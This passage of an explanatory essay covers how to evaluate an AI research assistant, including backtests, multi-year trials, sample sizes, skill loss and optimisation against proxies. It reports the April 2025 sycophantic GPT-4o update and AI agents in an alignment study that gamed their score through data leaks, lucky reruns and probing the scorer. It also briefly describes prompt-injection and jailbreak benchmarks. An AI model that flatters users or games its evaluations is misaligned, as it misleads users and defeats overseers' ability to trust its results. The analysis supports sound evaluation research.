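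He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, describe their dated models as giving a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. Their caution makes sense, because dated models are usually small. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the 1913 model has about 7 billion. The team could use such models to test whether a procedure, such as criticising each plan before choosing, leads to better choices. The result might not carry over to a much stronger model, and the team would learn little from it about how good the current assistant's judgment is.

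Using only recent outcomes lets the team test its current model, but leaves little time to see how the research turns out. Zhong and colleagues, for example, had eight months of later papers. If an assistant's training data ends in June 2026, three-year outcomes for projects that began after that date will arrive in June 2029 at the earliest. Outcomes for projects that began in 2024 will arrive in 2027, but the assistant may already have read about their early results and reception.

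Research organisations have records of old plans, abandoned projects and internal results that never appeared online. Backtesting on these records would reduce the risk that a model already knows the outcomes, because a current model is unlikely to have seen them, even if the projects finished years ago. The records would also include the failures that published papers leave out.

### From the model's choice to the researcher's

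All these tests measure a model's choices, but the team wants to know whether researchers choose better with its help. Suppose that on 100 pairs of old plans, the assistant picks the better one 70 times and researchers working alone pick it 65 times. Both are right on 55 pairs, only the assistant on 15, only the researchers on 10, and neither on 20. With the assistant available, researchers would be right 70 times if they always followed it, 65 times if they ignored it, and 80 times if they could always tell who was right when they disagreed. The assistant's own score is 70 in all three cases, so it doesn't show how much the assistant would help.

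Pan and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of advice. They trained a small model to choose between directions and passed its recommendations to a separate AI agent working on 41 new software tasks. The agent completed 14.6% of the tasks without advice, 33.7% with the small model's advice, and 39.0% when the advice was always correct. These gains are encouraging, but the team had found the decision points in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the agent received advice where it was likely to matter. People might also be less willing than an AI agent to follow the advice.

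The team could run the same test with people by showing researchers the assistant's advice on a random subset of the pairs of plans. Leakage can affect people too, because alignment researchers may remember how well-known projects turned out. Unpublished plans would again help, as would recruiting participants from neighbouring fields, although those participants would be less like the assistant's real users.

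### A checklist for the team

A sound backtest of the assistant would meet these conditions:

- Outcome: the team scores choices against its own three-year definition of success, rather than against citations or resemblance to later papers.
- Cases: the team draws projects by lot from everything that began in the period, including abandoned and unpublished work.
- Dates: it dates each project by its first public trace. It prefers outcomes the model cannot have read about, and otherwise estimates leakage with an older model.
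- Information: search tools return only material from before the decision, and the plans contain no names or later edits.
- Order: the assistant sees each pair both ways round, and an answer counts only if it stays the same.
- Comparisons: the team also scores the previous version, researchers who don't know the outcomes, and simple rules such as always choosing the plan from the group with the better record.
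- Untried options: where experiments are cheap, the team runs the rejected ones as well.
- People: researchers make some of the choices with the assistant's advice and some without it.

Even a well-designed test may be too small. The 400 projects make at most 200 separate pairs of one success and one failure. If the old and new versions of the assistant disagree on 40 of those pairs, the new version must be right on at least 27 of the 40, a lead of 7 percentage points across all 200 pairs, before the team can reasonably rule out chance.

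A version that passed would have shown that it is better than its predecessor at picking alignment plans when it cannot look up or remember how they turned out. This would be stronger evidence than high ratings for its plans, because the verdicts are about completed research. But the test would cover only plans that people wrote in 2023, mostly without much help from AI, and would not cover the assistant's other work, such as running experiments.

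The benefit to researchers would also be smaller than the lead in the backtest. If half of all plans succeed and a researcher chooses between two randomly drawn plans, the choice affects the outcome only about half the time, when one plan would succeed and the other would fail. Even if researchers followed every recommendation, a 7-point lead would therefore bring at most about 3.5 more successes per hundred projects. A three-year trial with 200 researchers could not reliably detect an effect that small.

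## Running long-run holdouts and multi-year trials

Proxies, surrogate indices and backtests all need true outcomes to check against, so someone eventually has to wait for them. Large platforms sometimes use long-run holdouts for this.

### What platforms found when they waited

Facebook tested sending people only a few highly relevant notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, reports that people used Facebook less at first. The company let the experiment run for a year, and use slowly recovered until it was higher than with the usual notifications.

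In another experiment, Facebook made content worse for a random group of users by removing some of the quality signals it normally uses to rank posts, such as those that push down clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one month this group, the "minimal integrity holdout", was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years it was less active overall.

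YouTube found a faster reversal when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less. By three months, watch time had risen above that of a holdout group.

A company that stopped these experiments after three weeks would probably have made the wrong decision each time. But the published evidence is thin. None of these accounts gives a margin of error, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the decline after two years.

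More often, an effect keeps its direction but changes in size. Pinterest tested badges, the small counters on an app's icon, for more than a year. According to Sigerson and colleagues, badges raised daily users by 7% soon after the test began but by only 2.5% later. Launching them was still the right decision, but the early figure overstated the benefit almost threefold.

The platform experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But most tests end within three months, so most companies' records would not show reversals as slow as Facebook's, which took one to two years to appear. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic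 public evidence is scarce.

### Why reversals cluster in content quality

A click shows that an item looked appealing before the user knew how good it was, whereas a return visit the next month depends more on how good the items turned out to be. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' earlier workshop had found that appeal and quality diverge, so the two measures can disagree. For instance, Facebook's internal research found that posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be ones users called "bad for the world".

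Lower quality can directly increase activity. When Microsoft deliberately showed some Bing users less relevant search results, they worked harder to refine their searches to complete the same task. Over time they lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. An evaluator who counted searches in the first week could have mistaken the extra work for enthusiasm.

Participants also named some pricing changes, as well as games that charge players more aggressively. A game company that does this collects the extra revenue at once but loses players later.

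A research assistant could follow the same pattern. Vague answers would prompt more follow-up questions from researchers, and exciting but unsound ideas would make them use it more. But people on a platform eventually notice poor content and leave, whereas a researcher may never learn that the assistant's advice against a project was bad, because nobody runs that project. A holdout that tracked only usage could therefore look favourable for years, so the team in the running example needs its judges' verdicts however long the holdout lasts.

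### Pandora's 21 months

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of adverts for almost 35 million listeners from 2014 to 2016. Nine groups covered every combination of three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 adverts per break, while a large control group kept the existing schedule.

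On Pandora, 1% more adverts reduced listening time by about 0.02% at first and by about 0.07% by the end of the experiment. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months, and Goli and colleagues calculate that an experiment of a month or two could have understated it threefold. Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or leaving altogether. Less than a fifth came from shorter listening on the days they used Pandora.

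How long a trial must last depends on the outcome it measures. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. Effects on listening again took more than a year to settle, but effects on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months.

Goli and colleagues also checked whether Pandora could have learned the same thing without an experiment. They took the 18 million listeners in the control group, whose adverts varied for ordinary reasons, and applied several standard methods:

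| Method | Estimated change in listening from one more advert an hour |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Comparing listeners who heard more and fewer adverts | −3.5% |
| The same, adjusting for age, postcode and past behaviour | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand between regions and age groups | −11.5% |
| Following the same listeners over time | −6.6% |

The experimental estimate for the listeners in the last row was −2.3%, so that method overstated the effect almost threefold. Adjusting for more characteristics made the simple comparison worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears an advert. People who listened for many hours used up the available adverts and then heard fewer per hour, so heavy listening lowered the rate of adverts, while a lower rate of adverts also increased listening. The ordinary records suggested that more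 adverts discouraged people from paying for a subscription, but in the experiment more adverts led more people to pay for the version without them.

The team's logs of who uses its assistant could be misleading in the same way. If researchers ask for more help when their projects are going badly, heavy use will correlate with poor results even if the assistant helps everyone.

### Trials with researchers

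Trials that measure how AI affects people's work are much smaller than platform experiments. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running them in the summer of 2025. They discussed 16 studies, whose samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Three difficulties were specific to AI: the model may change during the study, evaluators must decide what the control group may use, and people in that group can easily get the treatment. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings may not reflect what companies have learned from their own trials.

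A trial registered in January 2026, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla, 2026), comes close to what the team has in mind. The researchers plan to follow 128 economists, mainly PhD students and junior women, for about 24 months. Half will receive a specialised tool that gives structured feedback on their papers, and the other half will get feedback from a general-purpose AI. The main outcomes are papers submitted, papers published, job satisfaction and work-life balance.

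The trial will last long enough for some papers to reach journals, although publication in economics is slow. But its outcomes would not satisfy the team's definition of success, because a tool that helped people submit more papers of the same or slightly lower quality would do well on the first measure. The team would need to add judges who read the work.

### Six months of access or three years

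The team's written definition of success covers work from the six months after it draws lots, judged three years after the draw. The team could make that judgment even if everyone received the assistant after those six months. A true three-year holdout would withhold the assistant from the control group for all three years.

The two designs measure different effects. Let *Y*(1, 1) be a researcher's outcome with the assistant in both the early and later periods, *Y*(1, 0) the outcome with early access only, and *Y*(0, 0) the outcome with no access. The effect of continued access is the average of *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), and the lasting effect of brief access is the average of *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0). Huang, Wang and colleagues (*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, 2023) point out that standard surrogate methods estimate the lasting effect of brief access, although companies usually want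 to know the effect of a permanent change.

Their alternative predicts a treatment's effects one period at a time, using each period's intermediate results to forecast the next. They tested it on two experiments at the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. It reduced bias by about 60% on average compared with two simpler forecasts. It still relies on a version of the surrogacy assumption, which is hard to satisfy in research.

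A six-month holdout is probably enough to judge individual projects. It is much easier to ask people to wait six months than three years, and the projects are mostly complete by the time the control group gets the assistant. The comparison wouldn't be perfectly clean, because the control group could then use the assistant to extend or publicise their earlier work. The team needs a longer holdout to study whether researchers lose skills or whether a whole field starts pursuing similar ideas.

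### A frozen assistant or an evolving one

Practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested using a fixed snapshot of a model as one way to keep the treatment from changing during a trial. But the results would then describe an outdated tool, and keeping the snapshot may be impossible if another company supplies the underlying model and withdraws it.

If the assistant keeps changing, the trial measures the effect of always having the latest version, which is closer to how people will use the tool. But the result could be good even if one revision was harmful, because several others were useful. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of individual refinements as an unsolved problem.

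A useful compromise is to let the control group keep the version that was current when the team randomly assigned the groups, while the other group receives every revision. Everyone then has an assistant, and the trial tests whether the revisions have improved research. Because the team uses proxies to choose its revisions, the trial also directly tests those choices. If proxy scores rose for three years but the group with the revisions did no better research, the team would have good reason to distrust the proxies. But a few months of revisions may have only a small effect, so this comparison should run for longer than a single project.

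### Refusal and leakage

Some researchers will refuse to work without AI, as some programmers did in METR's second trial. Giving the control group a general-purpose AI, as Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla intend, makes refusal less likely. It also narrows the question to whether the specialised tool adds anything to what people already have. The answer helps in deciding whether to offer the tool, but the difference between the groups is likely to be smaller and therefore harder to detect.

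Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla take two precautions to keep the control group from obtaining the specialised tool. Each participant receives a personal access link that cannot be used from two internet addresses at once. The control group will also get full access when the trial ends, so its members have less reason to seek it early.

Some people will not stick to their assigned group. If 10% of the people offered the assistant never use it and 20% of the control group find a way to, the groups differ in actual use by 70 percentage points instead of 100. A true benefit of 10 points will appear as 7. The team should still compare the groups as originally drawn, because people who decline the assistant may differ from those who accept it. Dividing the 7 points by 0.7 recovers the effect on people whose use depended on the draw, provided the offer affects outcomes only by changing who uses the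 assistant.

Pandora had a similar problem. It scheduled between 3 and 12 adverts an hour, depending on the group, but the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0, partly because the company often had no suitable advert to play. Goli and colleagues used the random assignment to groups to estimate the effect of the adverts people heard. This method loses precision, which was acceptable with 35 million listeners but would not be in a trial of 200 researchers.

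### Ideas shared between groups

Researchers with access links can still share the assistant's suggestions with the control group. If one of them mentions a good experiment it suggested to a colleague in that group, both projects improve and the trial understates the benefit. The trial can also overstate the benefit, because researchers with the assistant might start the most promising projects first and leave the control group with worse ones. The resulting gain would largely vanish if everyone had the assistant.

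Assigning whole research groups to one condition or the other keeps most of these conversations on the same side. It also requires more people, because colleagues' projects tend to succeed or fail together. If *m* projects share a group and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the number of projects needed rises by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten researchers in each group, one project each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The team's 200 researchers would form 20 groups and provide about as much information as 105 researchers assigned individually.

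Individual assignment is therefore the more practical choice, with two precautions. People who work on the same project should be in the same condition, and every participant should record where their main idea came from. These records would miss some influences, but they would show whether much of the control group's work began with the assistant's suggestions.

### How many researchers the trial needs

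Let *p*₁ be the share of good projects without the assistant and *p*₂ the share with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent projects needed in each arm is about:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If the assistant raises the share of good projects from 30% to 40%, the numerator is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) = 3.53. Dividing by 0.01 gives 353 projects. Detecting an effect half as large would take almost four times as many projects.

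| True effect and conditions | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 30% against 40%, one project each | 353 researchers |
| 30% against 35%, one project each | 1,372 researchers |
| 30% against 40%, but one verdict in ten is wrong | 573 researchers |
| 30% against 40%, with the leakage described above | 729 researchers |
| 30% against 40%, three projects each | 565 projects by 189 researchers |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the outcomes of projects by the same researcher, because able people tend to succeed repeatedly. The adjustment used for research groups then gives a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, which raises the number of projects from 353 to 565.

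The team has 100 researchers for each arm. With one project each, it could reliably detect a rise from 30% to about 49%. With three each, it could detect a rise to about 44%, but the projects would take 18 months and the last verdicts would arrive four years after the draw. Further projects would add little. At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number from 100 people would provide only as much information as about 333 independent projects, fewer than the 353 required.

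Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla's trial is also limited by its sample size. With 64 people in each arm, it can reliably detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome, that is roughly the difference between 30% and 54% success. They calculate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take 393 people in each arm.

### Using each researcher twice

The team could get more from the same 200 people by having each do one project with the assistant and one without it, in random order. Differences in ability would then largely cancel out, because the trial compares each person with themselves. If the correlation between a person's two outcomes is 0.3, detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 247 researchers instead of 706. With 200, the team could detect a rise from 30% to about 41%. People may also be more willing to take part, since everyone gets to use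 the assistant.

The weakness of this design is that the assistant's influence may outlast its use. Someone who has the assistant first may carry a good idea or a new habit into the project they do without it. If half of a 10-point benefit carried over, the team would measure an average benefit of 7.5 points. They can check for carryover by comparing only the first projects, although that comparison has much less statistical power.

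Researchers might also save the projects best suited to AI for the period when they have it, as some programmers did in METR's trial. The team could prevent this by asking each researcher to register two projects in advance, then randomly choosing which one gets the assistant. But then the assistant cannot help choose projects, which may be its most valuable function. Registration would therefore suit a trial of an assistant that only plans and runs experiments, while separate groups are better for testing advice on which projects to choose.

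### People who leave

Three years is long enough for many participants to change jobs or lose interest. If the team needs verdicts on 353 projects in each arm and expects to get them for 80%, it should recruit 442 per arm. Recruiting more doesn't remove the bias that arises when the people who leave differ between the groups. For example, researchers might leave the control group because they want better tools, and the most ambitious might leave first.

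Suppose each group starts with 100 researchers and 10 drop out. Of the remaining 90, 45 succeed with the assistant (50%) and 36 succeed without it (40%). If all the missing researchers in the assistant group failed and all those in the control group succeeded, the true result would be 45 successes against 46. In the opposite case, it would be 55 against 36. The data are consistent with any effect from −1 to +19 percentage points, before allowing for chance.

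The best protection against dropout is to need as little as possible from people who leave. At the start of the trial, the team can ask each researcher for permission to send their existing plans, code and results to the judges, even if the researcher later stops answering emails. The team can then still count people who have left the trial.

### What researchers can do without the tool

An assistant can improve someone's current project while making them worse at research without it. It can also teach them something useful that lasts. Evaluators who measure project success only while people have the assistant cannot separate these lasting effects from its direct help.

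Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of possible skill loss among doctors performing colonoscopies at several centres. When working without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or working conditions could explain some or all of the fall.

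Randomised experiments give clearer evidence, although their results differ. Trattner describes one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better on practice mathematics problems but worse than a group without AI once the help was gone. A tutor designed to guide students through the work largely prevented the worse performance. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers with AI learned an unfamiliar software library less well. However, Karny and colleagues (2024) found no later loss of skill in a decision-making task.

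In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to check facts by using an AI system, also called Althea, that checks facts with them. One group explored evidence through the system, a second read its verdict and sources, and a third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group, who checked claims themselves. About ten days afterwards, everyone who returned judged new claims without the system.

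| Activity | Correct immediately afterwards | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Read Althea's verdict and sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Checked claims themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Althea's large immediate benefit did not carry over to new claims. This finding is fairly secure, since Churina and colleagues randomly assigned people to the first three groups. The advantage of checking claims oneself is less certain, because they did not randomise that group alongside the others, and only 45.8% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been unusually keen or able. The experiment also doesn't show that Althea damaged anyone's skills, because its users later did about as well as people who had read the news. A single session with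 a median length of 14 minutes could hardly have revealed the effects of months of use.

Trattner proposes a protocol that measures the immediate and lasting effects separately. It starts by testing everyone without AI, then randomly assigns them to practise with AI, practise without it, or do something unrelated. Straight afterwards, people who practised with AI tackle new problems, with the tool randomly available for some and not for others. After a delay, everyone takes another test without it. The results give two quantities:

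- Tool-removal cost: among people who practised with the tool, the average score with it available minus the average score without it.
- Epistemic transfer effect: the average delayed score of people who practised with the tool minus that of a comparison group, with nobody using the tool during the test.

In Trattner's invented example, people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. Practising with AI therefore taught them as much as ordinary practice, and 10 points more than no practice. If having the tool also raises their immediate score by 20 points, the tool-removal cost is 20 points. Despite its name, this cost does not mean that anyone has lost a skill, since even an excellent mathematician would do much worse without a calculator.

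The team can adapt this protocol using old, unpublished plans whose outcomes it knows. After six months, each researcher would choose the better plan in 20 pairs without the assistant, having already judged other pairs with and without it. Suppose the assistant's users choose correctly 72% of the time with it and 60% without it, while the control group scores 64% without it. The tool-removal cost is 12 points (72 − 60) and the transfer effect is −4 (60 − 64). The assistant helps with the task, but its users may be slightly worse at it alone than if they had never used it. Their skill could have declined, or the control group's could have improved through practice, so the team should also test everyone before the trial.

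These tests need far fewer people than a comparison of project outcomes, because each researcher makes many choices. If skill varies across researchers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 100 researchers in each group would be enough to detect a transfer effect of about 6 points, but a 4-point loss like the one in the example would be inconclusive.

The same calculation makes a small three-year holdout more worthwhile. If 20 researchers work without the assistant and 180 use it, the team could reliably detect only a very large effect on project success, such as a rise from 30% to 60%. But it could detect a difference of about 10 points on a test of unaided judgment, if nearly everyone took it. A 10-point loss would matter even if the assistant were always available, because researchers need their own judgment to notice when its advice is wrong, and the team will need people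 with that judgment to give the three-year verdicts.

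## What happens when a tool is optimised against its proxy

People running clinical trials and product tests usually need to know whether a proxy gives the right answer about one change. The team in the running example will instead use its proxy to score many versions of the assistant, keep the best, build new versions from it and score those too. This repeated selection favours versions that scored well by luck and versions that raise the proxy without improving research. A proxy that is good enough to judge a single change can therefore still mislead a team that uses it to select many changes.

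### Picking the luckiest version

If the team measures ten versions and picks the highest scorer, it faces the winner's curse. The winner is probably better than average, but luck has probably also raised its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect. Its simplest example, quoted in the article *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one, and on average the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85.

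Versions of an assistant do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. Let the unit be the standard deviation of the versions' true effects, and let *e* be the standard deviation of the proxy's error. If both follow a bell curve and the average new version is exactly as good as the current one, picking the best gives:

Apparent gain = *k* × √(1 + *e*²)

True gain = *k* / √(1 + *e*²)

Here *k* is the average value of the largest of several random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

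| Versions compared | Error (*e*) | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 |

If the standard deviation of the true effects is 2 percentage points of project success, a team with ten versions and *e* = 3 would expect almost 10 more successes per hundred projects and get about one. The team could correct its expectation by dividing the apparent gain by 1 + *e*², but it would need to know *e*. It could estimate the part of *e* that comes from chance by repeating the measurements, but it would have to wait for the three-year verdicts to learn the rest.

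Selection does some good in every row of the table because the average new version is no worse than the current one. In practice, the average new version may well be worse. If it is worse by one standard deviation and *e* is 3, the best-scoring of ten new versions will appear 3.87 better than the current version but will on average be 0.51 worse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the top scorer if it beat the current instructions. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 separate questions not used for selection. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. When the system selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher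 than its accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Choosing a version because of a lucky score can also block later progress. If the current version's score is ten points too high, the team may reject a new version that is really five points better because it scores lower. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this, although their experiments could not isolate the cause.

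### Changes that move only the proxy

An expert at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave an example that doesn't depend on chance. A company notices in its experiments that changes which increase use on day 7 also tend to increase it on day 60. It then starts sending people a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day 7, but the company can't infer from its old experiments that more will open it on day 60. If the notifications also annoyed people into leaving, use would rise on day 7 but fall by day 60, which is a surrogate paradox.

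The company could distinguish this problem from luck by repeating the measurement. If a version had scored well by luck, its score would usually fall the second time, whereas the notifications would raise day-7 use every time. Running a larger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Optimisation can also push a tool beyond the range in which anyone has checked the proxy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts past outcomes accurately but fails when someone uses it to choose the treatment with the best predicted outcome. When the best setting is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model recommends 1 and predicts 90% of the best possible result, but the actual result is zero. Similarly, more ambitious research plans may lead to better research only up to the point where nobody can carry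 them out.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimise it. The mechanisms are random error, extreme values, a proxy that does not cause the outcome, and deliberate gaming. With random error alone, the true outcome would still improve as the proxy did, but by less than it appeared to. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments that optimised language models against a proxy reward. The "gold" reward, which stood for the real goal, did not keep rising, so simple random error could not have been the only problem.

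### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-known failure of this kind. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

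OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

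People tend to like agreeable answers, so the GPT-4o update's success in A/B tests was unlikely to be due to chance, and a larger test would probably have favoured it too. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An assistant trained on researchers' ratings could similarly learn to praise weak plans.

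OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. The episode supports this policy, but the company does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. A rule that blocked every update testers had doubts about might also block many good ones.

### An alignment problem with a score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving AI agents an alignment problem that they could optimise directly. The task was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker, less accurate one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents tried to increase this measure:

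Gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% accuracy if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chat responses. Their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

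However, the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become part of the search, so the 0.97 probably reflects, in part, luck and tricks that work only on this dataset.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports how the top two methods performed on tasks the agents had not optimised for. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding.

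The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the margin of error. This is only weak evidence that the ideas fail at scale, because they tested a single idea with a simple set-up. Anthropic describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it recovered 0.78 in the original experiment.

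Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. They exploited patterns in the data that gave away the answers, repeated training runs until one happened to score well, or used the scoring system to work out the answers. The researchers had worked hard to prevent such tricks but predicted none of the ones they saw. They disqualified the entries they caught. When they closed some loopholes, the agents found new ones.

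### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the full report on Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 study of ten faults in language models, describes stronger protections. For each fault, the agents' score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved every one. The researchers chose among the leading methods using a further benchmark that the agents could not access. The last test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the responses. The researchers did not use its results to select anything.

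The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained. In the Petri audits, they reduced the bad behaviour for almost every fault.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. In a separate experiment, the agents optimised against only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. The winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks that had not been used to select them.

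Most of the benefit may also come early in the search. For two faults, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from different places in the agents' rankings. On prompt injection, where a lower score is safer, a method near the bottom scored 7.8, the middle one 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Eight methods are too few to establish a general pattern, but we would expect these results if the later gains were partly luck or tricks that work only on the benchmarks.

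Scores for following instructions also fell with all ten of the chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The researchers had rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 points in instruction following.

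### Research without a score

Agents have more difficulty when the task is an open-ended question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to AI agents. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and further computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

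The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors'. But they dismissed those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then settled on less ambitious questions. They used less than half of their budget for running the model.

The agents could use AI reviews of their drafts as a proxy. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to cheat. The reviews were a useful warning, but the agents could not think of a better approach.

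Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. A run with a different model on one of the questions had much the same problems. Since both papers were poor, the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Can volume replace taste?

Anthropic suggests that agents able to run many cheap experiments might find by brute force the ideas a researcher with good taste would have chosen. Evaluating ideas, rather than generating them, would then be the main bottleneck. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar approach to training language models, in which a system tries hundreds of AI-generated ideas in parallel and uses the results to guide the next ones.

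The August study gives this view some support. Agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. That result is impressive, although here the agent had used the audit to select its solution.

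A less optimistic reading is that the agents find whatever raises the score in the setting where they work, and much of it doesn't work elsewhere. The weaker coding results and the single-benchmark experiments support this. People also supplied some of the taste in April by choosing the problem and the measure and giving each agent a different starting direction. Without those directions, the agents converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline.

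The less accurate the proxy, the more versions a team must test to get the same true gain. When a proxy's errors are as variable as the true effects, picking the best of ten versions brings a true gain of 1.09 standard deviations. When the errors are three times as variable, the team needs about 2,000 versions to gain as much. If the errors are purely random, the team could instead get the same gain from ten versions by measuring each one nine times, which takes 90 measurements. If the errors arise because the proxy misses something important, repeating the measurements will not help, and a larger pool will contain more versions that score well because of that omission.

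When a fault has several good benchmarks, the agents' progress looks real. But the early measures available for advice about which projects to start are mostly experts' preferences, so an assistant optimised on them could get better at pleasing experts without picking better projects.

### Safeguards

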